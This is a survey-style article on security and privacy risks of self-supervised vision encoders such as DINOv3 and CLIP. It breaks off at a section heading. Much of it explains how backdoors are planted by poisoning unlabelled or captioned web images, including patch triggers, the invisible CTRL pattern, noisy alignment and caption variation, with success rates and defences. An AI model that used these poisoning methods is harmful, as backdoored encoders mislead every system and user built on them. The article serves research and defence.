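# Security and privacy risks of self-supervised learning and new vision architectures

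## How vision encoders are trained, built and attacked

A vision encoder is a neural network that turns an image into an embedding, a vector of numbers that other software can use in place of the pixels. Two photographs of dogs should yield similar vectors, and a photograph of a lorry should yield a different one. Engineers used to train encoders by supervised learning, in which a network learned to predict the labels people had given to a large set of photographs, usually the ImageNet collection. Other teams then reused the network. *Rethinking Transfer Learning for Industrial Inspection* (2026) attributes the rise of self-supervised learning (SSL) to the limited size and variety of labelled collections. In SSL, the training task comes from the images themselves, so the size of the training set is limited only by the number of images available on the web.

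SSL encoders are now components of medical imaging tools, robots, image search and chatbots that accept pictures. Researchers had some reason to expect them to be safer than their supervised predecessors, and much of the security work since has tested whether that reasoning holds.

### From unlabelled images to many tasks

*DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo et al., 2025) describes how Meta's researchers built one of the best-known vision encoders. They started with about 17 billion images from public Instagram posts that had already passed the platform's content moderation. They computed embeddings for these images with an earlier encoder, DINOv2, grouped similar images into clusters, and sampled evenly across the clusters to select 1.689 billion images. They then added images similar to those in a few chosen datasets, along with some complete public datasets. In short test runs, training on the final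 mixture instead of the raw pool raised the score on a landmark-retrieval benchmark from 63.3 to 85.9, but raised ImageNet classification accuracy only from 84.8% to 87.2%.

A person would need more than fifty years to look through the 1,689 million images at one per second. The checking therefore has to be automatic, and here the embeddings of an older encoder determined much of the newer one's training data.

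The main DINOv3 model has 6.7 billion parameters. Its first training phase ran for a million steps of 4,096 images each on 256 graphics processors. The team then trained several smaller networks to reproduce the large model's outputs, a procedure called distillation, and released all the models.

*Big Security Issues of Big Foundation Models* (Gong, 2023) uses traffic sign recognition as its running example. Someone who wants to read signs can download an encoder instead of training one, run a modest set of labelled sign photographs through it, and train a small classifier on the embeddings. Reading signs is then the downstream task. If the classifier is a single linear layer and the encoder stays unchanged, or "frozen", the classifier is a linear probe. A user with more data and computing power can instead fine-tune the encoder, which means training its weights further.

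Some encoders need no labelled examples. OpenAI trained CLIP, which has both an image encoder and a text encoder, on 400 million images with their captions. To classify a photograph, the user writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the one whose embedding is closest to the photograph's.

People download encoders mainly to save money, but also for their quality. With the encoder frozen, Siméoni and colleagues reached the best published results of the time on standard tests of object detection and image segmentation (marking which pixels belong to which object), beating specialist systems fine-tuned for those tasks. A frozen encoder also reduces computation, because one pass over an image can serve several tasks. *Encoder Winners Do Not Reliably Transfer Across VLA Backbone Scale* (2026), a study of robot control, uses four frozen encoders with public weights.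 *Foundation Models for Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2026) applies linear probes on frozen encoders to a security task, telling a live face from a photograph or mask.

The 200 most popular models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing model weights, make up 0.01% of its models and account for 49.6% of all downloads, according to its spring review (Hugging Face, 2026). These figures include language models, but individual vision encoders are also downloaded in very large numbers. One version of CLIP from January 2021 had 28.8 million downloads in Hugging Face's April 2026 listing and 6.4 million a month in August. OpenAI's *Model Card* for that encoder classes any deployed use, commercial or not, as out of scope.

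### The encoders in use in late 2026

DINOv3 remains the reference among encoders trained on images alone. A survey passage in *Unlocking the Potential of Vision Foundation Models for Multi-Task Dense Prediction* (November 2026) still lists it as the latest of its line. Most practical work uses its smaller versions. For example, *UltraBench 2* (2026) covers four of them, with 86 to 307 million parameters, for medical ultrasound.

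The CLIP family also includes Google's SigLIP 2 and Meta's MetaCLIP 2 and Perception Encoder, which all learn from images paired with text. Training for SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder used more than 40 billion such pairs. *TIPSv2* (2026) describes a newer image-and-text encoder with up to 1.1 billion parameters.

Which encoder family is better depends on the task. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) connected 70 frozen encoders to three small language models and averaged the results over eleven benchmarks. With Qwen3 as the language model and encoders of the same "Large" size, SigLIP 2 scored 52.6, the 2021 CLIP 47.8 and DINOv3 39.5. DINOv3 does much better on tasks that need precise information about each part of an image. Developers have therefore settled on a handful of encoder families rather than a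 single encoder.

### Training without labels

*Contrastive learning* starts from pairs of views. A view is a randomly cropped, recoloured or otherwise altered copy of a training image, and two views of one image should have similar embeddings. Jia, Liu and Gong (2021), in *10 Security and Privacy Problems in Large Foundation Models*, explain it through SimCLR, a well-known method of this kind. Each training step takes *N* images and makes two views of each, 2*N* in all. For a view *i* whose partner is *j*, the loss is

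$$\ell(i,j) = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

This is the InfoNCE loss. The vector *z* is the encoder's output after it passes through a small network, the projection head, which users discard after training. The function sim is cosine similarity, which runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for identical ones. The numerator grows, and the loss falls, when the two partner views have similar vectors. The denominator adds up the similarity of view *i* to every other view in the batch, so the loss also falls when the vectors of unrelated images become less similar. Without the denominator, the encoder could minimize the loss by giving every image the same vector, a failure known as collapse.

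In effect, the loss measures how well the encoder can pick out a view's partner from the batch. With 4,096 images there are 8,191 candidates, and random guessing gives a loss of log 8,191, or about 9.0. The temperature τ sets how strongly differences in similarity affect a candidate's weight. A similarity advantage of 0.5 multiplies the weight by about 148 when τ is 0.1, but only by 2.7 when τ is 0.5. The loss uses no labels for what an image shows, so any feature that survives cropping and recolouring will help to match views, including a mark planted by an attacker.

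CLIP uses the same idea but replaces the second view with a caption, so each image should match its own caption and none of the others in the batch. *The Spatial Blindspot of Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how SigLIP replaces this choice among many captions with a separate yes-or-no decision for each image-caption pair, which makes the result less dependent on batch size.

*Self-distillation* does without the unrelated images. BYOL, a method from DeepMind, has two copies of the network, a student and a teacher. The student receives one view and must predict the teacher's embedding of another. Only the student learns from its errors. The teacher's weights follow as a slow running average,

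$$\theta_{\text{teacher}} \leftarrow m\,\theta_{\text{teacher}} + (1-m)\,\theta_{\text{student}}$$

with *m* close to 1. The slow teacher, together with an extra prediction layer on the student's side only, prevents collapse in practice. DINO changes the target: both networks assign each view to a large set of learned categories, and the student has to reproduce the teacher's assignment. A balancing step keeps all images from landing in one category. For DINOv3 the team cut two large and eight small crops from each image and minimised a sum of three terms,

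$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DINO}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{iBOT}} + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KoLeo}}$$

where the DINO term compares whole crops, the iBOT term compares single patches that the student has to fill in, and the KoLeo term spreads embeddings evenly through the space. The same loss works at a scale that a university can afford. *Growing to See* (2026) gives a recipe for ImageNet alone, with 125,000 steps of 2,048 images.

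*Masked image modelling* hides parts of an image and trains the network to fill them in. In a masked autoencoder (MAE), the encoder processes only the visible patches, often a quarter of the image, and a small decoder predicts the missing pixels. After training, users keep only the encoder. According to Siméoni and colleagues, MAE encoders are a strong starting point for fine-tuning, while predicting embeddings of the hidden parts instead of their pixels produces more powerful and higher-level features.

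Current encoders combine these methods. DINOv3's iBOT term is a form of masked modelling, and SigLIP 2 adds self-distillation and masked prediction to caption matching. An attack that exploits one training objective may therefore also work, at least in part, on encoders classed under a different method.

### The networks themselves

A convolutional network slides small filters across the image. Each filter responds to a pattern among neighbouring pixels, such as an edge, and later layers combine these responses into larger shapes. The design assumes that nearby pixels are related and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. ResNet is the classic example. ConvNeXt is a modern one, and Meta offers versions of DINOv3 that use it.

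A vision transformer (ViT) cuts an image into square patches and turns each into a vector, or token, that also encodes the patch's position. A 256×256-pixel image split into 16×16-pixel patches becomes 256 tokens. In each layer, an operation called attention updates every token with a weighted mixture of all the others, so opposite corners of an image can affect each other from the first layer. Because attention compares every token with every other, doubling the number of tokens roughly quadruples the computation it requires. Most ViTs also have a class token that belongs to no patch, and the final prediction conventionally comes from this token alone (Mondal and Jagtap, 2026, *In Transformer We Trust*).

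State-space models, such as Vision Mamba, process tokens one after another and update a fixed-size memory with each one. Which information stays in memory and which fades depends on the tokens themselves. The computation grows in proportion to the number of tokens, whereas in self-attention it quadruples when the number of tokens doubles. Because an image has no natural reading order, these models usually scan it in more than one direction and combine the results.

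### What an attacker wants and can reach

Information security traditionally has three goals: confidentiality (no unauthorised access to information), integrity (no unauthorised changes to it) and availability (the system works when its users need it). Jia and colleagues sort ten problems under these headings. Six concern confidentiality. Four of those involve the training images: tracing whether someone's data went into a model, membership inference (deciding whether a given image was in the training set), reconstructing training images, and inferring sensitive attributes. The other two are theft of the encoder's design choices and theft of its weights. They place poisoning, adversarial examples and backdoors under integrity, and the waste of computing resources under availability. The headings describe the technique better than the motive, since a photographer who wants to know whether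 a company trained on her pictures can use the same membership test as a spy.

What an attacker can achieve depends on which part of the pipeline is within reach.

| Access | What the attacker does | Main threat |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Posts images or captions online for a crawler to collect | Integrity; availability if the aim is to ruin or slow training |
| Weights | Alters an encoder and republishes it | Integrity |
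| Inputs | Changes an image slightly before the system processes it | Integrity; availability if the change slows the system |
| Outputs | Sends images to a service and records the embeddings | Confidentiality |
| Gradients | Observes the weight updates that participants in joint training exchange | Confidentiality |

Gradients matter mainly in federated learning, where participants such as hospitals train a model together by exchanging proposed changes to its weights without sharing their images. A backdoor attacker needs access twice, first to the data or weights to plant hidden behaviour, and later to the input to add the trigger, a particular pattern that activates it.

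*New Emerged Security and Privacy of Pre-trained Model* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) also distinguishes white-box access, where the attacker knows the model's weights and training details, from black-box access, where the attacker can only submit inputs and read outputs. This distinction is less clear for systems built on public encoders. A company may keep its traffic-sign classifier secret, but if it uses a public encoder, an attacker can download the same encoder and study most of the system.

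Jia and colleagues compare a pre-trained encoder to an operating system for AI, and conclude that a flaw in it is a single point of failure for everything built on top. The comparison fits frozen encoders best, because their flaws reach every user unchanged. Fine-tuning changes the weights and might weaken a flaw, though this can't be assumed without testing. The variety of encoders in use also limits the damage from any one of them. But distillation and encoder-based data selection link encoders within a family, so they are probably less independent than a count of separate downloads would suggest.

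### Why researchers expected these encoders to be safer

In BadNets, an early and much-copied backdoor attack on supervised classifiers, the attacker stamps a trigger on some training images and relabels them as the target class. SSL on images alone has no labels to rewrite, which raised hopes that it would be harder to poison. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2019) offered related evidence in *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*. They found that classifiers coped better with wrong labels when training included the self-supervised task of predicting how far an image was rotated. In 2021, Jia and colleagues could cite only one poisoning attack on contrastive learning, and it worked only on image and caption pairs, where the caption acts much like a label. That seemed to fit the hope, but they also called the field largely unexplored, so the lack of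 attacks was weak evidence of safety.

The same 2019 experiments encouraged the belief that SSL would help against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered enough to make a model err but so slightly that a person would hardly notice. The rotation task improved resistance when the researchers combined it with adversarial training, in which a model trains on such altered images. Because the training still used both labels and adversarial examples, we can infer little about an encoder trained with neither. Later groups built adversarial training into SSL itself and obtained much more robust downstream classifiers, but this requires much more computation, and ordinary encoders are trained without it. When Siméoni and colleagues call SSL models robust, they mean that the models handle shifts in the kind of image, such as a change of scene or style, which is an easier test than an attacker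 searching for the worst possible change.

Overfitting creates a privacy risk because a model's outputs then differ between its training images and new ones, and membership inference exploits the difference. He and Zhang (2021), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Privacy Risks of Contrastive Learning*, found that contrastive models overfitted less than supervised ones and leaked less about membership. They trained the encoder and the classifier on top of it with the same dataset and used attacks designed for classifiers, so an attack aimed directly at the encoder might do better. However, they also found that contrastive embeddings revealed more than supervised ones about sensitive attributes of the people pictured.

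The last expectation was that a small local disturbance might affect a transformer less than a convolutional network, because attention draws on the whole image. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021) reported that transformers withstood adversarial examples better, and suggested that they depend less on fine local texture. In *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) blanked out 80% of each image at random, and the best transformers still classified up to 60% of ImageNet correctly. Random gaps are a milder test than a deliberate attack. The networks in such early comparisons also often differed in training data and augmentation, so it was unclear how much of the advantage came from attention.

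## Backdoors planted through unlabelled images

An attacker who posts images for a web crawler to collect can't change labels as the BadNets attacker does, because the images have none, but can choose which images carry the trigger. If the trigger appears only on photographs of one category, the encoder may learn to associate it with that category. *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (Saha, Tejankar and colleagues, 2021) was the first paper to test this on encoders trained on images alone.

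### A patch on one category

The experiments used ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 categories and about 127,000 training images. For each run, the researchers chose a target category, such as Rottweiler, and pasted a small coloured square at a random place on half of its training photographs. This poisoned about 650 images, or 0.5% of the data. They trained an encoder on this dataset, fitted a linear probe with clean labelled images, and then pasted the same square onto the validation photographs. They counted false positives, meaning photographs from other categories that the probe assigned to the target category, out of a possible 4,950.

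| Method | Training task | False positives, clean encoder | False positives, poisoned encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | Contrastive | 23 | 461 |
| BYOL | Self-distillation | 15 | 1,442 |
| MSF | BYOL, plus matching to similar images | 13 | 830 |
| Jigsaw | Put shuffled pieces in order | 47 | 58 |
| RotNet | Predict how far the image was rotated | 49 | 63 |
| MAE (fine-tuned) | Fill in hidden patches | 13 | 82 |

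These averages over ten pairs of category and trigger amount to 29% of the possible errors for BYOL and 9% for MoCo v2. Accuracy on clean images did not fall (BYOL's was 60.0% before poisoning and 61.6% after), so testing on an ordinary benchmark would not reveal the backdoor. Results varied widely between categories, with BYOL producing 289 false positives when the target was "vacuum cleaner" and 3,682 when it was "gas mask".

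The share of poisoned images also mattered. When the researchers poisoned every image of the target category, 1% of the data, MoCo v2's false positives rose to 1,683. At 0.05%, the attack had almost no effect. Adding the square to 5% of all images, regardless of category, lowered accuracy on patched images by only about five points. The attack depends more on the trigger appearing consistently with one category than on the number of poisoned images.

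### What the encoder learns from the patch

An experiment by Saha and colleagues rules out mismatched views as the source of their result. Random cropping sometimes leaves the square in only one of the two views of a poisoned photograph, and the loss then pulls the square's embedding towards the dog's. To test whether this drove the attack, they trained MoCo v2 with the square in only one of the two views each time. That should have made the attack stronger, but false positives fell from 461 to 52.

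They proposed that the encoder learns to detect the square because it looks nearly the same in both views and is therefore easy to match. Since the square occurs only with Rottweilers, the encoder comes to associate it with them. The low numbers for Jigsaw and RotNet fit this account, since neither method compares views, but they are weak evidence. Both encoders reached only about 20% accuracy, and an encoder that barely recognises Rottweilers is unlikely to associate the square with them.

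A later attack works even when the trigger appears in only one view. Chen, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment*, made composite images by placing a photograph of the target category beside an unrelated photograph with the trigger on it. Random crops often take one view from each half. With about 650 poisoned images in ImageNet-100, this "noisy alignment" attack succeeded on 65% to 97% of triggered images, depending on the SSL method.

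The two findings are probably compatible. In the 2021 control, the view with the square usually still showed the dog, so the encoder could match the views by the dog and learn to ignore the square, as it does a change of colour. In a composite, the view with the trigger shows nothing from the target category, so the encoder can lower its loss only by moving the triggered picture's embedding towards the target and discarding whatever else the picture shows. Chen and colleagues call this discarding of other content "noise compression" and blame its absence for the modest success of earlier attacks.

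### Are masked autoencoders safer?

MAE encoders are useful, and their false positives rose only from 13 to 82, but they were not tested under the same conditions as the other methods. Saha and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network because MAE did poorly with a linear probe on so few labels, and fine-tuning may itself have weakened the backdoor. MAE also used a vision transformer, whereas MoCo v2, BYOL and MSF used ResNet-18, a small convolutional network.

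*Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (Tejankar, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2023) provides most of the missing comparison. A poisoned transformer of the same size, trained with the contrastive method MoCo v3, gave 1,709 false positives with a linear probe and 686 after fine-tuning. A poisoned and fine-tuned MAE gave 98, averaged over four of the ten categories. Fine-tuning therefore explains part of MAE's advantage and the choice of network explains little, but masked modelling itself also seems to resist this patch.

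Other poisons may still work against masked image modelling. *Backdoor Attacks in the Supply Chain of Masked Image Modeling* (2022) treats poisoned pre-training data as one of three ways to backdoor these models, alongside poisoned downstream data and tampering with released weights. An attacker could also design a trigger for the task of filling in hidden patches, whereas the coloured square was designed for view matching. Current encoders such as DINOv3 combine masked prediction with view matching, so the result for a pure MAE may not apply to them.

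### An invisible trigger

A coloured square is easy to see and to crop out. *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2023) replaces it with a faint periodic pattern in the colour channels, where human eyesight is least sensitive. The pattern covers the whole image, so most of it survives any crop. The attack, CTRL, adds the pattern to photographs of the target category. The attacker needs a small set of such photographs but no knowledge of the encoder or how its owner will train it.

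They explained the effect with a simplified model. Let *x* be a photograph of the target category and *r* the trigger, and suppose that the embedding of the triggered photograph is a mixture of the two:

$$f(x_*) = (1-\alpha)\,f(x) + \alpha\,f(r)$$

The weight α, between 0 and 1, grows with the strength of the trigger. Training tries to make two views of the triggered photograph similar. Write *s*(*a*, *b*) for the similarity between the embeddings of *a* and *b*, and mark the second view with a plus sign. Multiplying out the mixture gives

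$$s(x_*, x_*^+) = (1-\alpha)^2\, s(x, x^+) + \alpha^2\, s(r, r^+) + \alpha(1-\alpha)\left[s(x, r^+) + s(r, x^+)\right]$$

The first term compares the photograph with itself, the second compares the trigger with itself, and the cross term compares the trigger with the target category. If α = 0.3, the first two terms contribute only 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58, even when the photograph and the trigger each match their own second views perfectly. The other 0.42 is available only if the trigger's embedding lines up with the target's. An encoder that maximises the total will therefore move the two embeddings together, without seeing a label. When the attacker later adds the trigger to a picture of something else, the trigger brings the target's features into that picture's embedding.

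However, the algebra leaves out the step in which cosine similarity rescales every vector to length one. After rescaling, the two views could match perfectly even if the trigger and the target category pointed in unrelated directions. The derivation therefore illustrates how the trigger and the category could become entangled, but doesn't prove that they must.

### Why a stronger trigger can fail

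From the same model Li and colleagues derived a lower bound. Let $\tilde{x}$ be a photograph from another category and $\tilde{x}_*$ the same photograph with the trigger. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[f(\tilde{x}_*)^\top f(x)\right] \geq \alpha - \frac{\epsilon}{2(1-\alpha)}$$

where ε measures how far short of perfect the encoder's matching of views falls. Only ε is divided; α stands outside the fraction. Li and colleagues prove it in two steps. Good matching of triggered views forces the similarity between trigger and target to be at least 1 − ε/(2α(1−α)). Unrelated photographs have a similarity of about zero on average, so only the trigger's share of the mixture counts, and multiplying by α gives the bound.

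With ε = 0.1, the bound is 0.23 at α = 0.3, peaks at about 0.55 when α is near 0.78, then falls to 0.40 at α = 0.9 and below zero at α = 0.95. A weak trigger contributes too little to the embedding, while a very strong one dominates it so much that triggered images resemble each other more than they resemble the target category.

A falling lower bound does not show that the similarity itself falls, so the measurements matter more than the bound. Li and colleagues found the 100 nearest neighbours of each triggered image in the embedding space and counted how many belonged to the target category. As they increased the trigger's strength in both training and testing, this share rose from 0 to 100% and then fell back to 0. Attack success also rose and then fell, but it lagged behind this share, presumably because the classifier keeps assigning triggered images to the target category until they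 have moved some distance from it. In a supervised classifier, attack success rose to about 100% and stayed there.

### What CTRL achieved

The attack success rates below are for attacks that poisoned 1% of the training data. SimSiam is a simpler relative of BYOL, and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain 32×32-pixel images in 10 and 100 categories.

| Training images | SimCLR | BYOL | SimSiam |
|---|---|---|---|
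| CIFAR-10 | 85.3% | 61.9% | 74.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 68.8% | 42.3% | 83.9% |
| ImageNet-100 | 20.4% | 37.9% | 39.2% |

The success rate of at least 99% reported in the abstract requires a stronger trigger at test time. The poisoned training images carried a trigger of strength 50, and the table's results come from tests at strength 100. On CIFAR-10 with SimCLR, success reached 99% only when the test trigger had a strength of 250. The stronger trigger is more visible, but that may not matter much to the attacker, because a person might inspect a training set but often nobody looks at the images a deployed system receives.

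Fine-tuning the whole encoder reduced the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 only a little, from 86.3% to 71.7%. The backdoor also lowered accuracy on triggered images when the downstream task had different categories from the pre-training data. An encoder trained on poisoned CIFAR-100 images classified clean CIFAR-10 images with 55.7% accuracy and triggered ones with 20.5%. When the target category was missing from the downstream task, triggered images tended to be classified as a related category, such as "bus" when the target had been "truck".

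### Triggers and training augmentations

CTRL depends on the trigger surviving the random changes that create training views. Li and colleagues used cropping, flipping, colour changes and conversion to greyscale, but not Gaussian blur, a common addition that removes fine patterns. Chen and colleagues tested CTRL with and without blur on CIFAR-10, using four SSL methods. It succeeded on 40% to 81% of triggered images without blur and 11% to 22% with it, when guessing gives about 10%. On ImageNet-100 with blur, its success rate never exceeded 5%.

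*Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024; presented at CVPR 2025) showed that a trigger can survive and still fail to plant a backdoor reliably. The researchers tried to plant several invisible triggers that work well on supervised classifiers in SSL encoders, including a slight warping of the image and two Instagram-style colour filters. The average success rate was 11% for the warping and 21% to 26% for the filters.

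Their explanation starts from a perfectly trained encoder, one that gives identical embeddings to all augmented copies of an image. If greyscale conversion is one of the augmentations and the attacker chooses it as the trigger, a grey dog gets the same embedding as the dog in colour. Any classifier that uses these embeddings must then give both images the same label, which makes a backdoor with that trigger impossible. Real encoders are less exact, but training also makes them insensitive to changes that merely resemble the augmentations. Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier to tell warped images from ordinary augmented ones by their embeddings, and it performed poorly.

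They then optimised a trigger to differ from the augmentations in hue, saturation and brightness while staying close to the original image. The trigger succeeded 99% of the time on average. However, this attacker controlled the encoder's training, as in BadEncoder, an attack that modifies a finished encoder. The result shows which triggers an encoder can represent, but not whether someone could plant this one by posting images online.

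The choice of augmentations therefore affects security as well as accuracy. Adding blur disables one published trigger, but most projects publish their list of augmentations, and an attacker who knows or can guess the list can design a trigger that survives it.

### Does invariance cause the weakness?

SSL trains encoders to produce similar embeddings for altered copies of an image. Li and colleagues conjectured that this invariance explains both why SSL resists adversarial examples and why it is vulnerable to backdoors. If they are right, making an encoder more resistant to either attack would make it more vulnerable to the other.

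Some of the evidence supports their view. When Li and colleagues plotted the embeddings of a backdoored supervised classifier, triggered images formed a separate cluster with the target label, whereas in the SSL encoder they were thoroughly mixed with target images. Without labels, the trigger can become associated with the target category only through view matching, and the methods that don't match views resisted the patch.

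The case for a trade-off is weaker. Zhang and colleagues' argument about the perfect encoder counts against it, since each change that the encoder learns to ignore is one fewer trigger available to the attacker. The premise about adversarial examples is also doubtful. Li and colleagues support it partly with 2019 work by Hendrycks and colleagues, whose self-supervised task, predicting rotation, does not teach invariance. RotNet, which is built on that task, was among the methods that resisted the patch. Li and colleagues themselves present the link as speculation, and none of these experiments varied an encoder's invariance while measuring how well both kinds of attack worked.

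A direct comparison with supervised learning also gave mixed results. Chen and colleagues trained ordinary classifiers on Saha and colleagues' patched images, with correct labels. On ImageNet-100, the attack succeeded 25% of the time against the classifier and 34% to 70% against SSL encoders. On CIFAR-10, it succeeded more often against the classifier (81%) than against SSL encoders (40% to 69%). The narrower claim that view matching lets an attacker plant a backdoor without labels is well supported, but the idea that robustness to one attack requires weakness to the other is still a guess.

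### How repeatable the success rates are

Several groups have rerun the patch attack on ImageNet-100, most recently Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026). In *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking*, they tested six poisoning attacks in one framework. In the first two rows below, success is the number of false positives divided by 4,950.

| Who measured it | MoCo v2 | BYOL |
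|---|---|---|
| Saha and colleagues | 9% | 29% |
| Tejankar and colleagues | 14% | 42% |
| Li and colleagues | not tested | 8% |
| Chen and colleagues | 51% | 70% |
| Dai and colleagues | near chance | near chance |

It would be a mistake to quote any one of these numbers as the strength of the attack.

Li and colleagues shrank the photographs to 64×64 pixels, and Dai and colleagues describe the attack as highly sensitive to resolution. The choice of target matters at least as much. In the original BYOL runs, the success rate ranged from 6% to 74% across the ten categories, so a test on only one or two of them could give almost any result in that range.

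CTRL is just as erratic. On CIFAR-10, Dai and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 98% against SimCLR but about 10%, which is chance level, against MoCo v2. On ImageNet-100, it was close to chance throughout. Noisy alignment did much better in their tests, with success rates of nearly 100% on three SSL methods and about 85% on MoCo v2.

Backdoors also contribute little to some high success rates. BLTO, which trains a small network to generate the trigger, exceeded 90% on CIFAR-10 in Dai and colleagues' tests and reached 99% in Chen and colleagues'. But when Chen and colleagues tried the trigger on clean encoders, it still worked 80% to 90% of the time, because the added pattern itself resembles the target category. Poisoning accounted for only 9 to 18 percentage points. A success rate therefore means little without the same test on an unpoisoned encoder.

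Dai and colleagues found that even a weak backdoor makes images containing the trigger sit unusually close together in the embedding space, whatever the images show. They propose that owners of image collections use this clustering as a watermark to prove that a company trained on their pictures.

### Why defences for supervised models fail

Many defences against backdoors need labels. Activation clustering, for example, searches each labelled category for a small group of images that forms a separate cluster. When Li and colleagues supplied the labels, it still failed to identify the target category, because CTRL's poisoned images do not form a separate cluster. Neural Cleanse, which searches for a small pattern that makes the model assign every image to one category, missed the backdoor in every trial.

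Their test of SCAn, a defence that looks for statistical oddities in embeddings, found that a subtler trigger and the switch from supervised learning to SSL each lowered detection by about 35 percentage points. With false alarms held to 0.5%, SCAn caught 97% of triggered images when the trigger was a patch and the model was supervised. With CTRL's faint pattern as the trigger, it caught 63% in a supervised model and 28% in an SSL encoder.

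Adding enough random noise to the training images cut the CTRL attack's success rate to 16% and lowered accuracy by 2.1 points. But a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't tell how much noise is enough.

### Distillation and PatchSearch

Saha and colleagues proposed a defence that needs clean images but no labels. It trains a new student network, using only clean images, to reproduce the similarities that the poisoned encoder computes between images. The trigger never appears in these images, so the student gets no training on the encoder's response to it. With a quarter of ImageNet-100 as clean data, false positives fell from 1,683 to 38, while accuracy dropped from 50.1% to 44.6%. With 5%, accuracy was only 32.1%. Distillation also reduced the success rate of noisy alignment to below 1%, again with a marked loss of accuracy.

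The protection comes from the clean data, so developers who distil a large encoder into smaller ones using the same crawled images would have no reason to expect it. A team that could verify that a quarter of its training images were clean would already have solved much of the problem.

PatchSearch, a defence by Tejankar and colleagues, needs no trusted images. It trains an encoder on the suspect data and sorts the training images into 1,000 clusters by their embeddings. For each image sampled from a cluster, it finds the small region that most influenced the image's cluster assignment, pastes that region onto 1,000 other images, and counts how many move to the same cluster. A trigger moves many more images than an ordinary region does, such as part of a dog's ear. The search drops the least suspicious clusters after each round, so it scores only about 6% of the images. PatchSearch then trains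 a detector on the 20 most suspicious regions, runs it on the whole collection, removes the images it flags, and trains a new encoder on the rest.

The detector found about 98% of the poisoned images. Roughly half of the images it removed were harmless, but these made up less than 1% of the collection at the usual poisoning rate. Removing the flagged images cut the MoCo v3 transformer's false positives from 1,709 to 40 and barely changed its clean accuracy. i-CutMix, an augmentation that pastes random pieces of other images into the training pictures, alone reduced false positives to 242 and raised accuracy by five points. Combining the two methods left 19 false positives, fewer than the clean encoder had.

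PatchSearch requires a second round of training, which takes a lot of computation for an encoder as large as DINOv3. It also assumes that the trigger is a patch smaller than the objects in the picture. CTRL's pattern covers the whole image, so there is no region to cut out. Chen and colleagues could stop noisy alignment by removing random cropping from the augmentations, but accuracy fell from 66% to 36%.

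A newer approach, *The Platonic Defense* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026), screens images while the system is in use. It builds on the observation that large encoders trained separately tend to represent the same images as similar. It trains a small network to check whether a suspect encoder's embedding of an image fits the embeddings from trusted encoders such as DINOv2 and CLIP, and treats a mismatch as a sign of a trigger. The method needs neither labels nor poisoned examples, but the trusted encoders must be clean. Poisoned images on the public web might reach several encoders, and if the suspect and trusted encoders all learned the same trigger, there would be no mismatch to detect.

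### Web-scale training

All of these experiments are small by current standards. The largest, by Saha and colleagues, used the full ImageNet, with 1.3 million images; DINOv3's training set is about 1,300 times larger. They patched every photograph of Rottweilers, 0.1% of the data, and false positives rose from 52 to 1,013, about 2% of the validation images. Many other images were classified as similar breeds such as Dobermans. No published test appears to have poisoned the training of an encoder at DINOv3's scale, and the re-test by Dai and colleagues used ResNet-18 throughout. *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* (2026) reports that research has spread to object detection and to triggers tailored to each image, but this does not settle whether the attacks work at larger scale.

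How hard it is to poison a large dataset depends on whether the attack needs a fixed share of the images or a fixed number. If it needs a share of 0.5%, poisoning DINOv3's 1.689 billion images would take more than eight million pictures, which would be hard to post unnoticed. Saha and colleagues suggest that a few hundred might be enough in a large collection, but their experiments don't separate the effect of the number of poisoned images from the effect of their share.

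The poisoned share of the target category may matter more than either. Tejankar and colleagues added 700 poisoned photographs of one dish to ImageNet-100, which has no category for it, and tested the encoder on a food-recognition task. False positives rose from 28 to 3,127 out of a possible 5,000, one of the strongest results for a simple patch. Dai and colleagues found that two other attacks failed when the training set already held many clean images of the target. If so, an attacker would have little hope of capturing "dog" in a web-scale collection but a better chance with something rare, such as a new product or a little-known person. Nobody has tested this directly, though a test would take fewer resources than poisoning a billion images.

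## Backdoors planted through image and caption pairs

CLIP and similar models learn from images paired with captions, and whoever posts a picture online can usually write its caption as well. An attacker can therefore put the trigger on any picture and caption it "a photo of a banana". Training then pulls the embedding of the triggered picture towards that of the caption, so the caption acts much like a false label in BadNets. An attacker who poisons image-only training instead has to find photographs of the target category and rely on view matching to tie the trigger to them.

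Poisoning captions gives an attacker less control than poisoning labels. A supervised classifier has a fixed output for "banana", so a mislabelled image can only change how the network processes images. In CLIP, the caption's embedding can change too, so training can reduce the loss on a poisoned pair by moving the image embedding towards the caption embedding, the caption embedding towards the image embedding, or both. The attacker gets a trigger that works on new pictures only if the image encoder changes.

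Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, varied the captions so that training would change the image encoder rather than the text encoder. They collected many captions from the training set that mention the target and spread them over the poisoned pairs. Training can fit these pairs more simply by changing how the image encoder responds to the poisoned picture than by changing the text encoder, which would require moving the embeddings of many different sentences whose words also appear in clean pairs.

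### Three pairs in three million

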